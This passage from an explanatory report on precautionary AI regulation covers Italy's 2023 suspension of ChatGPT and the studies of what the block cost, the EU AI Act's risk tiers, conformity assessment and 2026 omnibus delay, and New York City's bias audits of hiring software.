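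This calculation quantifies Gardiner's condition that people care little about gains above a guaranteed minimum. People come close to meeting that condition when γ is 2 or more, but not with logarithmic utility. The calculation covers only gains in income, however. If AI also cures diseases and lengthens lives, people are weighing the risk to lives against the chance to save and extend them, and Jones finds that they should then accept considerably more risk.

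Jones leaves out learning, so nobody in his model can wait for better evidence or stop after an early warning. He also says he is not trying to give an exact answer, because the answer depends on quantities that nobody can measure precisely, such as the curvature of utility. Economists can estimate that curvature from how people save, insure and invest, but none of those choices puts everyone's survival at stake.

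## Italy's suspension of ChatGPT in 2023

Regulators seldom have probabilities and payoffs like those in the economists' models. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, suspected from press reports and a few checks of its own that ChatGPT was breaking privacy law. On 30 March it ordered OpenAI, the American company that had released the chatbot four months earlier, to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy while it investigated. It used a power to restrict data processing temporarily under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Although the Garante did not cite the precautionary principle, it took protective action before it had established all the facts, which is what the principle is about.

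### An urgent order

News of a data breach led the Garante to open an inquiry into ChatGPT as a whole, according to its later decision on the case, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). On 20 March 2023, a software fault showed some users the titles of other people's conversations in place of their own. OpenAI confirmed that strangers might also have seen subscribers' names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their payment cards.

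The order of 30 March, which Diffchecker's *Provvedimento del 30 marzo 2023* gives in two machine translations, does not mention the breach. It has four other grounds:

- OpenAI gave no privacy information to users, or to the other people whose data it had collected.
- It had no suitable legal basis for training its models on personal data. The GDPR requires one for any use of such data, and consent is the most familiar.
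- ChatGPT sometimes got facts about people wrong, so OpenAI was processing inaccurate personal data.
- OpenAI's terms excluded children under 13, but it did not check anyone's age, so young children could receive unsuitable answers.

A four-member panel normally makes the Garante's decisions, but its president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed this order alone under a rule for cases too urgent to wait for a meeting. The order would have lapsed if the panel had not ratified it within about a month. The panel ratified it on 8 April.

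The order did not specify how OpenAI should comply. The company could hardly pick out the data of people living in Italy from an enormous body of training text, so it blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy. Carlo Blengino, a lawyer writing on the mailing list of Nexa, a research centre in Turin, thought this was the only way to comply without closing the service worldwide.

### Nine conditions

On 3 April OpenAI offered to meet, and its executives spoke to the panel by video two days later. On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met seven conditions by 30 April. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) adds two more with later deadlines.

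| What the Garante required | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| A notice explaining to everyone affected how it trains on personal data | Published one |
| A way for people to object to the use of data about them obtained elsewhere | Provided an online form |
| A way to have false statements corrected or, if that was impossible, the data erased | Took requests by form or email, and kept studying how to make corrections |
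| A link to the notice that people would see before signing up | Added links, and a pop-up for existing users |
| Consent or "legitimate interest" as the legal basis for training on users' data, instead of a contract | Chose legitimate interest |
| A way for users to keep their own data out of training | Provided an opt-out form |
| An age gate to keep out minors | Asked new users for their date of birth, refused under-13s, and asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm a parent's consent |
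| A plan for real age verification by 31 May, to begin by 30 September | Suggested several methods in May and chose an outside firm, Yoti, in September |
| An information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May, with content agreed in advance | Ran newspaper notices and an interview without the Garante's agreement |

Legitimate interest lets a company use data for its own purposes without asking permission, unless people's rights outweigh those purposes. OpenAI therefore did not have to ask everyone whose data it had used for consent, which would have been nearly impossible.

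OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT returned to Italy the same day. Anyone could verify some of the changes by reading the new notice or filling in a form. Other changes only partly solved the problem. ChatGPT could still produce false statements about people, and a child could get past the age gate by entering an earlier year of birth. OpenAI offered some of the new controls throughout Europe, so users outside Italy benefited from the order without losing access to ChatGPT. The EU's data protection authorities also set up a joint task force (Privacy Laws & Business, *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*).

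### The fine and its annulment

The investigation continued for another year and a half. In a decision of 2 November 2024, announced that December, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. It found that OpenAI had not notified it of the breach, had given people too little information, had no system for checking ages and had not carried out the earlier campaign as instructed. It also found that OpenAI had not proved that it identified a legal basis before it began training on personal data. The GDPR puts the burden of proving compliance on the company, but OpenAI did not have to prove it to anyone before releasing ChatGPT. The strong version of the precautionary principle would have required that proof before release.

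OpenAI appealed. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount, and a year later the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision on jurisdictional grounds unrelated to OpenAI's treatment of personal data. Under the GDPR, a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the regulator of the country where it has its main European base. Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that base on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had begun the proceedings that led to the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that were already complete by then. The judge, Damiana Colla, held that it should have passed the case to Ireland because it had not yet made a final decision.

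Colla did not consider OpenAI's nine other grounds of appeal, so she did not decide whether the company had broken the law. She also wasn't reviewing the 2023 suspension. She mentioned that the GDPR still lets any national regulator take provisional measures when people's rights need urgent protection, even if another country's regulator is in the lead. The annulment therefore doesn't show that the Garante was wrong to restrict ChatGPT, though the Garante can't rely on the fine as confirmation that it was right.

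### What the block cost

The ban gave economists a natural experiment, because OpenAI cut off one country with almost no warning while its neighbours kept access. If Italians' work changed and the work of similar people elsewhere did not, the loss of ChatGPT was a likely cause.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared 1,786 software developers in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France, all of whom used GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. The main measure was whether a developer published a release, a version of a program ready for other people to install. On an average day, about 2.4% of the developers who belonged to a company or other organisation did so. In the first two working days of the ban, that share fell by 1.2 percentage points in Italy relative to the other countries, a drop of about half. Over the next three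 working days, there was no significant difference.

Italians also looked for ways around the block. Google searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose sharply on the first working day. The number of people using hard-to-detect entry points to Tor, an anonymity network, rose by about 9% that week. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that developers had probably lost time finding a way back to ChatGPT and then returned to normal.

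The study's headline result, that releases fell by half, is uncertain. Releases are rare, and given the margin of error, the true fall could have been anywhere from about a tenth to nine tenths. Developers' total activity did not fall significantly, and those with no listed organisation showed no effect.

A year later, the same economists replaced the paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). It used data on more than 36,000 developers, added Spain to the comparison and covered the four working days before and after the ban. The economists found no significant overall change in the amount or quality of output, though Italians resolved fewer of the bugs and requests listed on their projects. But less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to record some output in the first two working days after the ban, and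 project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The economists suggest that beginners had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes because they could not spot them, but acknowledge that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed developers for longer in *Beyond Code* and reached a different result. They compared 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced productivity, measured as the number of new projects, saved changes and proposed changes, by 6.4%. Developers also took up fewer new programming languages. Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days are too short to reveal such effects because software is developed through repeated rounds of design, testing and feedback. That could explain why they found an overall loss and the earlier study did not.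 The disagreement about beginners is harder to explain. Bonabi and colleagues found that beginners' productivity gained most from ChatGPT, while Kreitmeir and Raschky found that beginners did better without it.

Investors seem to have expected losses too. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, estimated how much of each firm's work ChatGPT could do, and compared Italian firms with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. During the ban, the shares of the more exposed Italian firms did about 9% worse than those of the less exposed. They found no significant change in the Italian stock market's total value, and suggest that the ban may have protected large listed companies from smaller rivals that could have used ChatGPT to catch up. The exposed firms' shares did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT came back, which suggests that investors were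 worried about future regulation as well as the four-week ban.

The published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), focuses on financial analysts. During the ban, analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies, and forecasts became less accurate.

Together, the studies suggest that the ban did modest harm to individuals and businesses in the short run. They provide little evidence about the effects of a longer ban, or of a ban now. The models behind ChatGPT in early 2023 were much worse at programming than current ones, and developers could still use other AI tools such as GitHub Copilot, so losing access to today's best models would probably do more harm.

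None of the studies measures the value of the privacy that the order protected. Many of the people it was meant to help did not use ChatGPT. OpenAI had collected their data from the internet, and their output on GitHub would not reflect the benefit of a new right to object. A full comparison would also need to estimate what OpenAI would have changed, and how soon, without the ban. Whether the changes justified a four-week loss of 6.4% of developers' output depends on that estimate and on how much people care about privacy.

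### Whether the Garante acted too soon

Blengino complained that the Garante had not explained why the matter was so urgent. ChatGPT had been available for four months, and OpenAI had already fixed the fault that exposed users' data. The Garante sent its first formal request for information on 4 April, five days after issuing the order. Blengino also disputed one of the order's four grounds, because OpenAI did have a privacy notice. Another contributor to the mailing list, Guido Vetere, thought the Garante could have begun by asking for an explanation and advising the public to be careful. The Garante has since taken a milder approach to tools that imitate real people's faces and voices. After complaints about deepfakes, it investigated and then warned users of services such as Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff (Garante, 2026).

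Defenders of the order can reply that the weak version of the precautionary principle recommends this kind of temporary measure, which the regulator can reverse when it knows more. The Garante also had some evidence when it acted. It could confirm without a long investigation that ChatGPT did not ask for users' ages, and its staff had run tests in which ChatGPT got facts wrong. OpenAI held most of the remaining evidence, and the company began talks within days of losing access to the Italian market. Enrico Nardelli, a computer scientist, called the order formally faultless and correctly predicted that OpenAI could fix the main problems fairly quickly.

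This reply defends a temporary restriction better than it defends imposing one without asking questions first. The weak version also requires a regulator to consider the downsides of a restriction, and the order does not mention what users would lose. The order was temporary only in that the Garante could lift it; it had no end date. It could not undo the training that OpenAI had already done with Italians' data. It protected people in Italy from further leaks and unsuitable answers for four weeks, but its larger benefit was probably the pressure it put on OpenAI to make lasting changes. A letter with a one-week deadline, and a threat of suspension if OpenAI did not answer, might have produced much of that pressure without cutting off users.

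The Garante followed roughly this course with DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that suddenly became popular in January 2025. On 28 January it asked the two companies behind the service what personal data they collected, on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. It gave them 20 days to answer. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately and opened an investigation. Asking first delayed the order by only two days and gave the Garante a much clearer reason for urgency than the one it had stated in 2023.

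This kind of pressure works best on a company that wants to stay in the country. OpenAI did, and it negotiated, whereas the DeepSeek companies denied that the Garante had any authority over them. DeepSeek had also published its model's weights, so Italians could still run the model on their own computers without having to send their conversations to China.

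## The European Union's AI Act

The Garante could restrict ChatGPT only after OpenAI had released it. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, imposes some duties before release. Developers of certain AI systems must show that the systems meet the Act's requirements before selling them, and the Act bans the sale of a few kinds of system. In most cases, though, developers judge their own evidence. In 2026, the EU also postponed the most demanding of these duties by a year or more.

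### Four tiers

| Tier | Example | What the developer must do before release | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Scoring people on their social behaviour | Keep the system off the market | Regulators, if it appears anyway |
| High-risk systems | Ranking job applicants | Show that the system meets the Act's requirements | Usually the developer itself |
| Transparency duties | Chatbots and image generators | Build in notices or marks that identify AI | Regulators, after release |
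| General-purpose models with systemic risk | The most capable models | Notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce its risks | The developer, then the Commission's AI Office |

*Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, dates the first bans to 2 February 2025. They cover practices such as manipulation that is likely to cause significant harm. A regulator must show that a system falls under a ban, but the company cannot then avoid the ban by proving that the system is safe or useful. According to *Chapter II*, an unofficial guide to this part of the Act, fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

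Two further bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026, cover AI that makes child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A general image generator falls under these bans only if it lacks reasonable safeguards and people can foreseeably and repeatedly make such material with it without significant technical changes. Lawmakers did not need the precautionary principle to justify the bans, because the harm was already well known.

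The transparency duties require providers to disclose the use of AI, but not to prove that their systems are safe. Providers of chatbots must ensure that users know they are dealing with a machine, and providers of systems that generate images, sound or text must mark the output so that software can identify it as AI-generated.

The high-risk tier depends on what a system is for. Lawmakers listed eight areas, including employment, education, credit and policing, and added AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Tidemark, the imaginary agent that repairs hospital software, would probably fall outside this tier because the Act does not treat tools used only for cybersecurity as safety components. The main worry about Tidemark is that a criminal might misuse it, and a list of intended uses does not capture that risk well.

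### How hiring software gets to market

Once the Act's high-risk rules apply, a company will have to put a program that ranks job applicants through a conformity assessment, a check that the product meets legal requirements, before selling it.

1. The company decides whether its program is high-risk. Developers of listed systems can claim an exemption if the system poses no significant risk, for example because it only removes duplicate applications. They must document their reasons and register the system. A program that ranks people by profiling them cannot use this exemption.
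2. It designs the program to meet the Act's requirements. It must identify and reduce risks, examine its training data for bias, keep logs, write instructions for employers and make it possible for a person to overrule the program. It also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing and record-keeping.
3. It assesses itself. RGPD's *Annex VI*, a copy of the relevant rules, sets out three checks. The company confirms that its quality management system complies, examines its technical documents against the requirements, and confirms that its development process and its plan for monitoring the program after sale match those documents.
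4. It signs a declaration of conformity, which it must keep for ten years, attaches the CE mark found on many European products, and enters the program in an EU database. It can then start selling.
5. It monitors the program in use and reports serious incidents. If it substantially modifies the program, it must repeat the assessment, but changes that it planned and documented at the outset do not count.

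Nobody outside the company has to see the evidence before the program goes on sale. A national regulator can later demand the documents and order the company to fix or withdraw the program. The company therefore bears the burden of proof, but its evidence is checked only if a regulator asks for it.

The company also has some freedom to decide what counts as passing. The Act requires it to look for bias and correct it, but does not set a maximum gap between the program's scores for men and women. Technical standards should eventually make such requirements more precise, but they are late. In the meantime, AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has published a non-binding guide to conformity assessment.

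Employers that are public bodies or private providers of public services will have to separately assess how the program affects people's fundamental rights. An ordinary company that buys the program to recruit its own staff is exempt.

Self-assessment is normal in EU product law. It is quicker and cheaper than an outside check, and there may not be enough qualified assessors to examine every system. But it gives applicants little protection against a developer that is careless or overconfident. New York City, by contrast, requires an independent audit of some hiring software.

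### When an outside body checks

The European Commission's *Article 43*, an annotated text of the rule on conformity assessment, shows that developers assess their own systems in seven of the eight listed areas. The exception is biometrics, which covers systems that identify people at a distance, categorise them by their physical traits or infer their emotions. Their developers may assess them without an outside check only if they have fully applied official standards or specifications. If none exist, or if the developer has applied only part of them, it must go to a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to check products.

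A notified body examines the developer's quality management system and technical documents. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the body also monitors the quality management system after approving it. It can ask for the training data and, if it is not satisfied with the developer's tests, run its own.

This is a third-party assessment, although the developer usually chooses and pays the notified body. To discourage leniency, the Act requires notified bodies to be independent of the developers they assess and puts them under a public authority's supervision. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public regulator does the assessment instead.

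For AI inside a product, the product's safety law determines whether an outside body is involved. If that law lets manufacturers assess their own products by following official standards, they may still do so, provided they also follow standards covering the AI requirements. Notified bodies that already check such products may assess the AI in them for 18 months from 27 July 2026, and must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. This avoids a queue, but some bodies will assess AI before completing the Act's full approval process.

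The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring software and the other listed systems without a new law. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment is working and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Because a frontier model has no single purpose, lawmakers used computing power instead of purpose to decide which models deserve special care. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer can argue that its model is an exception but must supply the evidence. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact.

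According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, all developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. RGPD's *Article 55* states that the developer of a model that poses systemic risk must also evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce risks from its development, release and use. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and none of them requires the developer to get permission before release.

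The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts for the Commission and published in July 2025, turns these broad duties into procedures. Its safety chapter recognises the role of the precautionary principle where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment. Signatories promise to proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. This resembles the strong version of the principle, except that the developer sets the threshold for acceptable risk and decides whether the model meets it.

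Outside evaluators provide some check on that decision. Signatories must have qualified, independent evaluators test the model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests, and give them enough access, information and time. There are two exemptions:

- The model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a comparable model that has already met the Code's conditions for serving as a safe reference.
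- The signatory searched early, for instance through a public call, and could not find a qualified evaluator. It must then take the resulting uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The first exemption saves developers from commissioning new tests for every small update, but relies on them to judge fairly whether a model is similar. The second is sensible while there are few qualified evaluators. But it is weaker than the rule Brundage and colleagues propose for auditors who cannot get access, because under the exemption missing evidence only adds to the developer's uncertainty and does not count as a failure. Signatories must send the AI Office any reports from outside evaluators, or explain which exemption applied.

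The Code is voluntary, but most of the relevant developers have signed it, according to the European Commission. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Developers can use the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act, though signing it doesn't create a legal presumption that they comply. *Article 55*, another guide to the Act, explains that developers that follow neither the Code nor an official standard must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

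### What the AI Office can demand

For the first year that the duties on general-purpose models applied, the Commission could not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents. It can also evaluate a model itself if the documents do not settle whether the developer has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to appoint independent experts for these evaluations and to request access to the model, including source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. A 2026 Commission regulation sets out the procedure. An earlier draft of the regulation also covered the model's weights and the computers that run it, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*.

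If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the AI Office can require the developer to reduce that risk. The Office can also restrict the model's availability or have it withdrawn, and the Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. None of these powers requires proof that the model has already caused harm. But withdrawal comes after release, which is too late if the developer has published the weights.

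In 2026 the AI Office also became the only regulator for most AI systems built by the company that made the underlying model, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. For example, if OpenAI sold hiring software built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise it, but a national regulator would supervise similar software that a small company built on OpenAI's model. In this new role, the AI Office can inspect companies' premises, order them to keep data, appoint outside auditors and make companies' promises legally binding. If one of the systems it supervises in this role needs assessment by a notified body, the Commission assigns the work, but the developer still pays.

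### The digital omnibus

These new powers came from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed it in November 2025 to simplify the Act. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that the European Parliament backed its own version in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. The final law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk duties were due to begin.

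| Duty | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for listed high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems on sale before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| A national sandbox for supervised trials in each country | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
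| Bans on AI-made child abuse material and non-consensual sexual images | None | 2 December 2026 |

The omnibus did not change the dates for general-purpose models. It moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime, so the Commission will write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

The European Union gave two main reasons for the delay. Standards and guidance were late, and many countries had not set up the authorities that would supervise developers and approve notified bodies. Companies would have had to spend heavily to comply with requirements that nobody had fully explained. Executives from more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had made a similar case in July 2025 when they asked for a two-year pause.

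Critics objected that the public would suffer from the delay. More than 100 civil society groups and trade unions opposed the wider package of digital reforms that included the proposal. The EU's data protection authorities supported simpler rules but were concerned about the delay, and asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency.

The delay also affects people after 2027. A high-risk system that is already on the market when the rules begin does not have to comply until its developer significantly changes its design, and the developer may keep selling new copies. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) The hiring company therefore has 16 more months to launch a program that could avoid the assessment. Many programs will lose the exemption quickly because developers update software often, but the exemption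 gives companies a reason not to change old designs.

The omnibus does not clearly violate the precautionary principle. Lawmakers postponed the duties because they were unsure how companies would comply, while the principle addresses uncertainty about whether an activity is harmful. The weak version of the principle also lets them weigh the cost of acting. Job applicants keep some protection from privacy and discrimination law in the meantime. But the EU could have delayed only the duties that depend on standards and kept simpler ones, such as registration and telling applicants that an employer is using AI to assess them. That would have cost companies less than the full regime and shown regulators and researchers early on which systems were on the market.

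### Whether this is precaution

Scholars and policymakers disagree about whether the Act applies the precautionary principle. Those who think it does can point to the bans, which apply even if no one has yet been harmed, and to the computing threshold, which applies before anyone has shown that a particular model is dangerous. The Commission also invoked the principle in its February 2025 guidelines on the bans, which cite the EU treaty article on precaution in environmental policy when explaining what counts as "significant harm". Under the guidelines, regulators should consider indirect and systemic harm as well as direct harm. Carla Gulotta (2026), in *The European Normative Response to the Data Society*, calls this the Commission's first use of the principle in relation to AI.

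The EU courts have a stricter idea of precaution. *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002) concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. The Council of the EU banned this use in 1998, fearing that bacteria would become resistant and that related medicines would stop working in people. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had found no immediate risk, and Pfizer challenged the ban in court.

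The Court of First Instance upheld the ban. It held that the EU need not wait for proof but may not rely on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk". Officials must first obtain a scientific risk assessment, as thorough as the circumstances allow, from independent experts. They may reject the experts' conclusion, as the Council had, but they must give reasons with scientific support of at least equal weight.

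Much of the AI Act would not count as precaution by this standard. Lawmakers settled the high-risk list through an impact assessment, public consultation and political negotiation, without a scientific assessment of each use like the one the court expected for virginiamycin. The computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a rough substitute for evidence about what a model can do. Crossing it does not make a model dangerous, and developers may find ways to build a dangerous one with less computing. The Act's definition of risk, which AGORA's *EU AI Act* reproduces, combines the probability of harm with its severity. This definition works better for harms whose probability people can estimate than for those whose probability is unknown.

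The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models come much closer to the precautionary principle. The Office can have independent experts evaluate a model and can act on a substantiated concern without waiting for proof. A panel of independent scientists can also alert it to a systemic risk. This sequence of scientific evaluation followed by a political decision is roughly what the court required and the Commission recommended in 2000.

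None of this makes the rest of the Act unlawful. *Pfizer* concerned a ban on particular substances, and the courts give lawmakers wide discretion when they write general rules for a market. Under the test in *Pfizer*, only part of the Act is precautionary in the EU-law sense.

In *The Transformation of European Risk Regulation*, Verónica Vargas and De Gregorio (2026) similarly find elements of precaution in the bans and the threshold, but argue that EU digital law as a whole has moved away from precaution. Food safety officials can test a substance, whereas harms such as misinformation or lost privacy are hard to measure. Lawmakers have therefore judged digital risks by their effect on fundamental rights and democracy, and have left much of the assessment to the companies they regulate. This explains why the Act relies on self-assessment. Some digital harms are easier to measure than others,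 however. For example, an auditor can count how often a hiring program rejects women.

Gulotta wants more precaution, arguing that the Act relies too heavily on companies' own assessments without credible public oversight and that the Commission interprets the bans too narrowly. Under the Commission's guidelines, which invoke the precautionary principle, a manipulative system that causes only bruises or temporary discomfort has not done significant harm. She wants the Commission to work with human rights experts to set common benchmarks for national authorities to apply.

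She also suggests that where a technology could seriously undermine fundamental rights, the only option may be to refrain from using it until science shows it is safe. One of her examples is deepfake tools on platforms that children use. This is the strong version of the principle, so Sunstein's objection applies. Her proposal for benchmarks does not depend on that version, because an outside authority could hold hiring software to a common standard without requiring certainty that it is safe.

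Other critics think the Act is already too precautionary. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, complained in a 2024 report for the Commission on European competitiveness that many EU technology laws take "a precautionary approach" by dictating business practices in advance. He gave the computing threshold as an example. The complaint has some force, since a developer whose model exceeds the threshold must test it, reduce the risks and report on them, even if the model turns out to be harmless. But the developer does not need a regulator's approval before putting the model on the market.

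The Act places a heavier burden on developers of high-risk systems. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, and that verification could add another €3,000 to €7,500. A study for the Commission put the cost of setting up a new quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000, which a start-up, unlike a large company, could not spread over many products. The omnibus therefore lets small companies use simpler documents and procedures. The European Union now says that the burden has been heavier than expected. However, developers of high-risk systems do not have to comply with their duties until December 2027 at the earliest, so nobody can yet compare these forecasts with the actual costs or with the harm the duties prevent.

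## New York City's audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain software to screen job applicants unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The law places an unusual burden of proof on employers, who must have the audit results before they use the software but may use it however bad those results are. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require such audits of commercial software. In the EU, most companies that sell hiring software will assess it themselves when the AI Act's high-risk rules take effect.

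### Which software, and which auditors

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a score, classification or recommendation about an applicant or an employee seeking promotion. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, interprets that phrase narrowly in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). An employer needs an audit only if it does one of three things:

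- It relies on the software's output alone.
- It gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- It uses the output to overrule a conclusion that it reached in another way.

The department's *DCWP AEDT Educational Roundtable with Audit Industry*, a presentation for auditors, gives an example of the last case. Staff choose ten applicants to interview, and software then removes those who are not a "good fit".

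Whether the law applies therefore depends on how the employer uses the software as well as on the software itself. Suppose two banks score applicants with the same program and also give them a written test. The bank that gives the score 60% of the weight and the test 40% needs an audit, but the bank that weights them equally does not. Applicants usually have no way of knowing which weighting a bank uses.

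The law places duties on employers and employment agencies, although most employers lease their software from a vendor. The city can regulate employers within its borders but not developers based elsewhere. As a result, neither the employer nor its auditor usually has direct access to the program's inner workings or training data, according to Wright and colleagues.

The department's rule requires an independent auditor to be capable of "objective and impartial judgment". The auditor must never have helped to develop, distribute or use the software. During the audit, the auditor may not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either. These conditions exclude the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the employer or vendor can still choose and pay the auditor. The department's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the department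 does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.

Before using the software, the employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rate at which the software favoured them, and the impact ratio. At least ten business days before using the software, the employer must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will be used and which characteristics it will assess. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

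### How the impact ratio works

If 500 men and 500 women apply for a job and the software passes 200 of the men and 140 of the women to the next stage, the selection rates are 40% and 28%. The auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate, so the women's impact ratio is 28/40 = 0.70.

American employers often compare this figure with 0.80, under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. A lower ratio suggests possible discrimination and a need to investigate, though it does not prove that anyone broke the law. To reach 0.80 here, the software would have had to pass 160 women. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the employer can publish the 0.70 and keep using the software, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

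Auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The combined figures can reveal bias against, say, Black women that disappears when the auditor looks at all women or all Black applicants. But the combined groups are often very small. In a worked example from the department, software selects 7 of 17 Native American women, compared with 215 of 412 white men, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more woman would have raised the ratio to 0.90. To avoid such unreliable figures, auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as Native American women do in this example. They must still publish the group's size and selection rate.

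If the software gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This comparison can miss a large gap among the highest scorers. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the women's ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview.

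The ratio also doesn't measure validity, which is whether the software picks people who can do the job. With enough applicants, a program that chose at random would score close to 1.00. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who tested an AI interview app by answering only in German and received 6 out of 9 for her English. An app that made the same mistake for everyone could pass a bias audit. A low ratio might reflect a real difference in relevant experience, but the auditor does not have to investigate whether it does.

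The required calculations also leave out age and disability. In 2023 a company settled a federal case over software that automatically rejected older applicants. Such software could still have excellent ratios for sex and race. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list the law's limited coverage of demographic groups among the problems they met while building a tool to automate its audits.

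The audit also does not measure the software's benefits, such as faster hiring or better recruits, or compare the software with the people who would otherwise read the applications. An employer might abandon software with a ratio of 0.85 and go back to recruiters whose own ratio, which no one has calculated, would be 0.70. A regulator following the weak version of the precautionary principle would want to know the recruiters' ratio before restricting the software.

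Auditors have considerable discretion even within these limits. The department lets them use data from only some regions or periods if the summary explains why. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also largely let auditors decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

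To find out how many employers were complying, Wright and colleagues recruited 155 Cornell University students to act as job seekers in October and November 2023. The students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and only 11 employers had published both. Most of the employers hire Cornell graduates, so the sample may not represent the wider job market. Of the 391 employers, 124 had no openings in New York at the time. Among the 267 that did, the students found 14 reports and 12 notices.

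These numbers are low, but they do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer with no report on its website might not use hiring software, or might give the output too little weight for the law to apply. It might have a report that the students failed to find, or have sent its notices by email, which the students could not see because they did not submit applications. It might also be using the software unlawfully because it had never heard of the law, was still looking for an auditor or had decided to withhold a bad result. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, a situation the researchers call "null compliance", so nobody can calculate how many employers are breaking the law.

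The researchers also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One said that it used such software elsewhere but had stopped using it for jobs in New York, so the law changed some behaviour. Whether applicants there were better off depends on how fair the method that replaced the software was.

The published results looked surprisingly good, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.80. But in a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that threshold. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.80 for two groups, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the software.

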